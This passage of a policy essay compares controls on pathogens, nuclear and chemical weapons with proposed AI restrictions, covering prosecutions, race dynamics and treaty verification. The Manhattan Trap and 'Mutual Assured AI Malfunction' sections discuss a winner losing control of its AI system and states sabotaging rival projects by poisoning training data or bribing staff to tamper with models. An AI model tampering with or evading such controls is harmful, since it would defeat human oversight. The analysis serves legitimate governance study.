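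Each person who wants access gives fingerprints and personal details, which the FBI checks against its records. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the rules, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. That year it granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally. It suspended no registrations and reported 14 possible crimes to the FBI. Most problems end in a plan to correct the fault, so a laboratory that reports its own mistake can usually expect to be inspected rather than prosecuted.

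It is hard to tell whether the system has stopped an attack. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of thefts. One shipment went missing in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. That is a good record, but nobody has comparable figures from before the rules. Someone with microbiological training could also isolate many select agents, including anthrax, from nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the list's rules on virus DNA and RNA cover whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences.

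Criminal laws that depend on technical lists can also fail for trivial reasons. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because the statute cited an old regulation that no longer listed it. Congress corrected the reference the following year.

### The anthrax letters

The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was an authorised insider and had helped investigators analyse evidence. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the case. The government had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million.

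The scientific evidence rested on four genetic variants that investigators found in the letter spores. They collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain, and the eight that contained all four variants all traced back to one flask in Ivins's care. A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2011 and agreed that the findings were consistent with the flask being the source. But it said that the same variants might have arisen independently and that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his misleading emails.

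If the FBI was right, registration and a criminal records check would not have stopped Ivins. He had no criminal record, but he had a long psychiatric history, and a panel of psychiatrists later found that the Army would have had grounds to deny him access if it had examined his files. In response to the case, President Obama ordered extra protection for the most dangerous agents in 2010, and officials selected 13. Laboratories that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff to report suspicious behaviour.

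### Butler and Kurtz

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler then told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later testified that he had no clear memory of doing so.

Prosecutors first brought 15 charges, mostly about plague samples Butler had collected in Tanzania. Four months later they added 54 more, accusing him of diverting drug-trial payments that should have gone to the university. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005), the jury convicted him on 44 counts about the drug-trial contracts and three about one parcel, which he had sent back to Tanzania without an export licence and with a false label. It acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of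 the plague charges.

Butler told the judge that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania and that he had agreed to return them. According to a critic's summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the judge accepted that the shipment was tiny, harmed nobody and would have received a licence if Butler had asked for one. David Malakoff reported in *Science* that the judge took seven years off a possible nine-year sentence. Butler served a two-year sentence, paid the university $250,000, retired and gave up his medical licence.

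The Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler* (2006) presents the prosecution as heavy-handed, and that criticism seems fair for the export charge. But most of the convictions were for fraud, and the university had begun looking into Butler's contracts six months before the vials went missing. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government jails scientists for paperwork violations. It does show that a false alarm about plague can lead to 69 federal charges against a researcher, which gives others a reason not to report missing vials.

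The case against Steven Kurtz was much weaker. Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, kept bacteria at home for exhibits about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in 2004, he called emergency services. Responders found his equipment, which led to a terrorism investigation. The bacteria were harmless, so the pathogen laws did not apply. Prosecutors instead charged him with mail and wire fraud over $256 worth of bacteria he had obtained through Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh, according to CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008). Congress had recently raised the maximum sentence for such fraud from five years to twenty.

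Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and suffered three strokes during the case, according to *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (Opinio Juris, 2008). Kurtz refused to plead guilty. In April 2008, four years into the case, a judge dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face", meaning that the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if the government had proved them.

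### What the rules did to research

M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected science. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the totals with American research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the results per million dollars.

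| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research also became more expensive where the rules did not apply. Dividing the increases for anthrax and Ebola by the control's increase leaves rises of about 3.7 times and 1.5 times. The rules cannot account for all of that. Biodefence funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably went to projects that produce fewer papers. Morse adds that the study did not allow for the cost of animal experiments or high-containment laboratories. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match grants to particular papers.

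The other measures were more encouraging. The total number of papers rose, new scientists entered the field, and research spread to more institutions. But authors left the field faster than in the control group, and some collaboration with foreign scientists on anthrax declined. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93 per cent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. The rules seem to have made the work slower and more expensive without driving most scientists away.

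Germany, by contrast, passed no new security law after its anthrax hoaxes in 2001. It relied on safety rules that go back to 1900 and require people who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state licence.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It had some clear successes. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and he received 20 years in prison.

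Many of the academic cases concerned disclosure, not theft. American agencies require grant applicants to report foreign jobs and funding, and prosecutors treated omissions as fraud or false statements. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 people. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 were about research integrity. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, though many others were in China, where the courts could not reach them. About 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

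At the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information against Hu. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu in 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after the Department of Energy told them that its forms had not required the disclosures at issue. Prosecutors did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his pay from a Chinese university and for tax offences. His sentence was two days in prison, which he had already served, and six months' home confinement.

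The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression. Prosecutions for espionage continued.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities that winter and published the results in 2023. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, though frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Xie and colleagues also traced researchers' addresses in published papers and found that a growing number had been returning to China, but this trend began before 2018, and China was spending heavily to recruit them. The China Initiative probably accelerated the departures,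 though nobody can say by how much. As with Qian, American science lost researchers to China, the country the prosecutors were worried about.

### What would become a crime in AI

The Gladstone plan of 2024 would have made some training runs illegal and asked officials to consider prison for people who publish the weights of powerful models. Prison makes more sense here than for most regulatory offences, because a fine cannot undo the release of weights and a rich company might treat the fine as a business expense. Executives are also easier to deter than terrorists. The State Department never adopted the plan, and Congress has not enacted its criminal provisions. The laws on frontier AI that California and New York passed in 2025 rely on civil penalties.

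Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The bill would ban AI imports from China and exports to it, joint research, and certain investments. Wilful violations of the trade and investment bans, which borrow their penalties from existing laws, could bring the prison sentences of up to 20 years that TechInformed (2025) reported. The research offence has no prison term, but an individual would face a fine of up to $1 million and lose federal grants and contracts, and an organisation would face a fine of up to $100 million.

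The research offence could still ruin an honest scientist. It covers any research "in collaboration with" a Chinese university, with no exception for work that both sides intend to publish. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to do the research, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government. The bill also adds the offence to a list of crimes for which the government can deport immigrants, including permanent residents. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover many spreadsheets. Downloading a Chinese model could count as an import, so Anthropic's comparison of Fable with Kimi K2.7 might have been illegal.

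Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would damage American research more than Chinese research. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it. PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

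Some campaigners want a treaty restricting AI training and research, though no such treaty is in force. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI, published a draft that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. A treaty binds governments, so each member would need its own law to punish offenders.

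A computing threshold is clearer than Hawley's definition because developers can estimate the figure before they start. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta published a model of that size in April 2024, so the draft would ban work that several companies could already do at that time. Some university laboratories could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations, which would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about two and a half weeks. The ban on research would be much harder to apply, because a scientist often cannot tell in advance whether an idea will make models more capable.

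Any criminal threshold would also have to be public, because a court could hardly jail a developer for crossing a threshold that the government refused to reveal. Executive Order 14409 can use a classified threshold because participation is voluntary.

### Narrow bans and real thieves

Defenders of criminal penalties can point to the ban on chemical weapons. American law allows life imprisonment for making or possessing them, yet few honest chemists worry about it, because nerve agents have little civilian use and the offence depends on purpose as well as substance, so peaceful work is legal. But prosecutors can stretch even a narrow law. They once used the chemical weapons ban against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had burned the thumb of her husband's lover by spreading irritant chemicals on the lover's door and mailbox. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014.

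A similarly narrow AI offence might cover stealing the weights of a frontier model or knowingly training one despite a published ban. Few academics would do anything close to either. A ban on publishing weights would affect many more people, since researchers use open-weight models every day and a developer may honestly misjudge how dangerous a release is.

Insider theft in AI is a real danger, and prosecutors already have laws against it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. The main law used in the case dates from 1996, so a new offence would have added little.

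Vetting would have helped less than its supporters hope. Fuchs had passed British security checks, Toebbe held a high clearance, and Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, was one of the Army's own anthrax experts. A ban on foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, a German refugee, but not Toebbe or Ivins, who were Americans. AI companies can limit the number of people with access to the weights, require two of them to approve any copying, and record every attempt. These controls restrict what a trusted employee can do alone, without requiring anyone to predict which employee will steal the weights.

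## Effects on rivals and allies

Secrecy rules, licences and criminal laws mostly bind people within a government's reach, but governments elsewhere may react to them. A rival may decide that it has to catch up quickly, and an ally that loses access may decide to build its own version. Critics say that treating a technology as a security asset therefore starts the race it is meant to win. Testing this claim requires knowing when the other country made its decision and whether it would have made the same one anyway. Historians know quite well when the Soviet Union and Britain decided to build atomic bombs.

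### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could run reactors for electricity and secretly divert the plutonium. Under their plan, only the authority could legally run such plants, so inspectors who found a national one would know it was illegal without having to work out its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a great lead by seizing those on its own soil.

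Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss inspection. He also refused to give up the veto.

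Each side had good reason to object. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and admitted inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified period. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union vetoed them in the Security Council in 1948.

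Better terms might not have saved the American plan for international control. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, writes in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* that Truman was only half persuaded of international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. American secrecy was probably not the main provocation, because Soviet spies had already reported on the project. Stalin was reacting to a bomb that worked and that the United States had used. The plan's failure still shows how hard it is for a country with a monopoly to offer restraint convincingly, since it wants everyone else to stop first.

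Rendall adds that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's future. By the time the danger was widely recognised, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons and found them very hard to give up.

### Britain's own bomb

The United States also shut out Britain, its closest partner. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to pool their atomic work, and in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war. Almost no one in Congress knew about these agreements. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data and barred officials from sharing it with any foreign country, including Britain. Senator McMahon reportedly said later that he would have written the law differently if he had known about the agreements.

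That October a small group of British ministers discussed whether to build a plant to enrich uranium. Two of them objected to the cost. According to an official who was there, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said he did not want any successor to endure the kind of talk he had just had with the American Secretary of State. He said Britain needed the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In January 1947 six ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

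Britain was interested in the bomb before the exclusion. Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, and its military chiefs already wanted bombs. But the law ruled out a joint programme, and Bevin's remark suggests that American high-handedness strengthened the case for independence. The Americans had some reason for caution, since Klaus Fuchs was working at a British atomic laboratory when he confessed to spying in 1950. His arrest wrecked talks on restoring cooperation. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after Britain had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs. The exclusion had made Britain spend years duplicating American work but had not stopped it from building the weapons, and Britain regained access largely by proving that it could build them without American help.

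### Sears's study of threats to humanity

In a doctoral thesis completed shortly before his death in 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers sometimes take extraordinary action against a danger to all humanity and sometimes fail to. The abstract, reprinted in the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, lists three detailed case studies: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty banning biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

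In each case Sears compared two accounts of the danger, one about protecting humanity and the other about protecting the nation. He explained which one prevailed by how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account had, and what leaders believed about the threat. He concluded that great powers can agree on exceptional measures when the account about humanity prevails, but that when the national one does, they fear one another more than the common danger and macrosecuritisation fails.

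Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Sears counts a case as a failure if somebody with standing warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a remedy, but states do too little to reduce the danger, so such failures necessarily leave people in danger. His substantive claim is that thinking in national terms causes the inadequate response. Testing it requires measuring how leaders think separately from what they do. If historians infer from the race to build the bomb that officials saw it in national terms, they cannot then use that outlook to explain the race. Rivalry might also cause both the national outlook and the failure. Three cases cannot settle this, especially as the AI case was far from over.

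Researchers also disagree about which cases succeeded. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, says that Sears counted nuclear proliferation and biological weapons among the successes. Belfield doubts that the biological weapons treaty should count, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt has succeeded for nuclear weapons.

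The American role in that treaty does not fit Sears's pattern neatly either. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly out of national interest, since his advisers thought that the nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help weaker countries. Belfield suggests the limits on missile defences as another example of great-power cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1972 largely because each expected the other to answer new defences with more missiles. Governments concerned only with their own survival can therefore cooperate if they believe competing would leave them worse off.

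### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by advocates of racing to build it, that the first state to succeed gains a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

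The first danger is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it was finished. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, if the Americans hid their progress, or if it thought it could win. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and enormous data centres are hard to hide. A rival that thought it could win would be so close behind that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Spying would not remove the problem, since it would let the rival keep up if it worked and give the rival more reason to attack if it failed.

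Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop and test safeguards. Even if the safeguards held, the few people in charge would command something stronger than any foreign army and could use it against their own country's institutions.

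Katzke and Futerman present the choice as a game between two states, with made-up scores. Here the American score comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

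The scores also show how much trust a state needs. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9

A chance of just over 11 per cent would be enough, so Katzke and Futerman believe inspections could be far from perfect.

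But the answer depends heavily on the scores. On their own assumptions, a state that holds back while its rival races ends up at the rival's mercy, which seems much worse than 0. If that outcome scores −100, the United States needs to be about 93 per cent sure that China will hold back too before it does so itself. They could reply that a race between both countries also deserves a very low score, and setting that at −90 lowers the threshold to about 56 per cent. If an American leader values winning alone at 12, more than the 10 for mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing scores higher however sure the United States is of China. The two sides can therefore use the game to identify what they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

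Inspectors also probably could not recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect one to stand out from civilian work because of its size and to have few ties to the rest of the economy. But in 2026, companies train their most capable general models for ordinary customers, so a data centre that might produce superintelligence could look much like one that produces a better chatbot.

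### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that an open American bid for superintelligence would provoke China, but they think the threat of retaliation could keep the peace by deterring both sides from seeking a monopoly. They call this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking a monopoly would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or bribe staff to tamper with its model. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling and power systems with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

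The scheme works only if the projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree not to fortify their sites, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences. They also propose placing large data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what counts as escalation, and using inspections to keep ordinary AI services from becoming targets. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

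Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not stop a project, and that bombing a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be an extraordinary risk. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. In the early 1960s, before China had a nuclear bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. Known sabotage of nuclear programmes, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran, has targeted states much weaker than the attacker.

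Deterrence could also fail because of a mistake. A missile launch is unmistakable, but there is no agreed way to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run. A state might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that fell behind in an AI race regularly resorted to military conflict. Players risk nothing by attacking, so the result is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, but it does not suggest that the standoff would be stable.

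### Mistaken races

Aschenbrenner would answer that the race exists whatever anyone calls it. He thinks an American lead would buy time for caution and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would neither attack beforehand nor resist afterwards and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. The United States had an atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but could not turn it into an agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been.

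Governments have also been wrong about whether they were in a race. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) collects examples. Germany decided against a full atomic bomb programme in June 1942, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The American project, which was meant to beat Germany, had barely started at that point.

In the late 1950s, US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked long hours on how to survive a surprise attack. In 1961, a secret estimate based on satellite photographs showed only four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. An earlier alarm about Soviet bombers was also mistaken. American analysts estimated that the Soviet long-range fleet numbered in the hundreds,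 and the United States built up a force of more than 2,500 bombers. In 1956, the Soviet Union had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers, which could not reach the continental United States.

Belfield argues that the main result was to bring forward dangerous weapons, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years, though these figures are guesses. He also treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, in October 1961, as a response to an American speech that revealed the missile gap was false, but Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech. Belfield acknowledges that American officials also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to take longer to get the atomic bomb than it did.

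The missile case shows how secrecy can prolong an error. Analysts such as Ellsberg trusted the early estimates partly because they were highly classified, and few outsiders could challenge them. But openness does not always reassure a rival. Nixon publicly renounced germ weapons and the United States destroyed its stocks, yet Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating and expanded their own programme.

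It is hard to say whether China is now racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that its government is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. A secret Chinese programme might leave few public signs. Chinese companies do compete hard to build better models, but that is different from a state project to gain a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start such a project if it becomes convinced that the United States already has.

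### Allies after the June cut-off

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treating British and French users the same as Chinese ones. While the models were still offline, RUSI argued that the order had shown allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting settled nothing.

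RUSI links the order to growing demand for "AI sovereignty", the ability to build and run AI without depending on another country. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, which includes support for open-source tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

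The order did not start these plans. The Commission had promised the cloud law in April 2025, more than a year earlier. The defence companies' plan was probably well advanced before the order, since several large firms could hardly have organised a joint model within days. Europeans were already worried about depending on American technology after Trump's tariffs of 2025, when Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. The order gave supporters of these projects a vivid new argument, much as Bevin's unpleasant conversation with the American Secretary of State gave one to supporters of a British bomb, which the military already wanted.

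Chinese open-weight models were also spreading before June. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It also reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Other regions are developing their own models. In February, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model. Cost and the freedom to adapt a model explain much of this interest. The June order added another reason, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. If foreign customers move to Chinese models, American officials will have less influence over how those customers use AI.

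Independence from American technology will be hard to achieve. European developers still rely on American chips, and the makers of the satellites advertised as free of American rules found some controlled American parts in them. The government also lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days, which made replacing it less urgent. New spending and changes of supplier would be better evidence of the order's effect than announcements that were already in preparation. Britain tested a bomb six years after it was excluded, so the effect on allied AI programmes may not be clear for some time.

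## Where strict control worked and how far the comparisons reach

Britain built its bomb after the United States stopped cooperating with it, but most of the other countries that could have built one never did. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, counts only ten that ever built them. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record, along with the destruction of nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons, is evidence that strict control can work.

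### How inspectors track nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, bars every other member from having them, and promises those other members help with nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the members without weapons do not divert material from reactors to bombs.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and must be chemically separated from it. Few plants can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so the IAEA can monitor the material without having to control what physicists know.

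Each country reports its stocks, and for each plant the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nobody has taken any nuclear material, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be close to zero. Inspectors check the figures by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and analysing samples. They also leave cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It tries to do so within a month for material that could go into a bomb almost at once, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

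Nuclear material accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors there depend heavily on cameras and seals.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while they visited its declared sites, partly at the same complex. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked members to sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs, which can pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium, and most have signed. But inspectors can only report what they find. The IAEA's board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested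 a bomb in 2006.

### How much credit the controls deserve

Many countries with the skill to build nuclear weapons decided against it for reasons that had little to do with inspections. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Sweden had a weapons programme and gave it up in the 1960s as the cost and domestic opposition grew. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure, which worked because both depended on the United States for their defence. South Africa disarmed around 1990, as apartheid and the Cold War were ending.

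Kennedy's forecast is also a poor guide to what would have happened without controls. He had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect seven years later, probably only six countries had the bomb, so the weapons were already spreading more slowly than he had feared.

Still, there is good evidence that controls on equipment and materials mattered. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, spread reactors and training around the world. Vermeer accepts that the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the later system of control. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their licences.

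Pakistan got around the suppliers' controls by using stolen centrifuge designs and buying parts from many small companies, and the head of its enrichment programme later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and it gave up its programme two months later. Controls probably mattered most for countries like Libya, which had to buy nearly everything abroad, and least for rich American allies.

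The treaty depended on an agreement between rivals. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports the argument that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. The United States and China have no such understanding about AI.

### The destruction of chemical weapons

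The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons with no exception for great powers. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stationed inspectors at the destruction plants to watch workers burn or neutralise the poison. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

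The treaty also had to deal with civilian industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The treaty therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Factories that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them, and OPCW inspectors visit under rules that protect trade secrets. American chemical companies helped design these inspections and supported the treaty.

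The destruction covered only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The great powers also gave up relatively little, because their generals had come to regard gas as unreliable and nuclear weapons served as a deterrent. They would find it much harder to give up something their economies use every day.

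Both treaties require governments to declare what they have and let foreign inspectors check it under published rules. Weapon designs stayed secret, but neither treaty relies mainly on the tools that critics of securitisation attack. The two cases are strong evidence that governments can contain a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence against the claim that secrecy hides errors.

### Chip controls and the Chinese lag

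Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Few technologies offer such a narrow chokepoint. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

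The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap at a single site, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on the roofs. From these they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each about 0.76 times as powerful as an Nvidia H100, and 8,000 older ones. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

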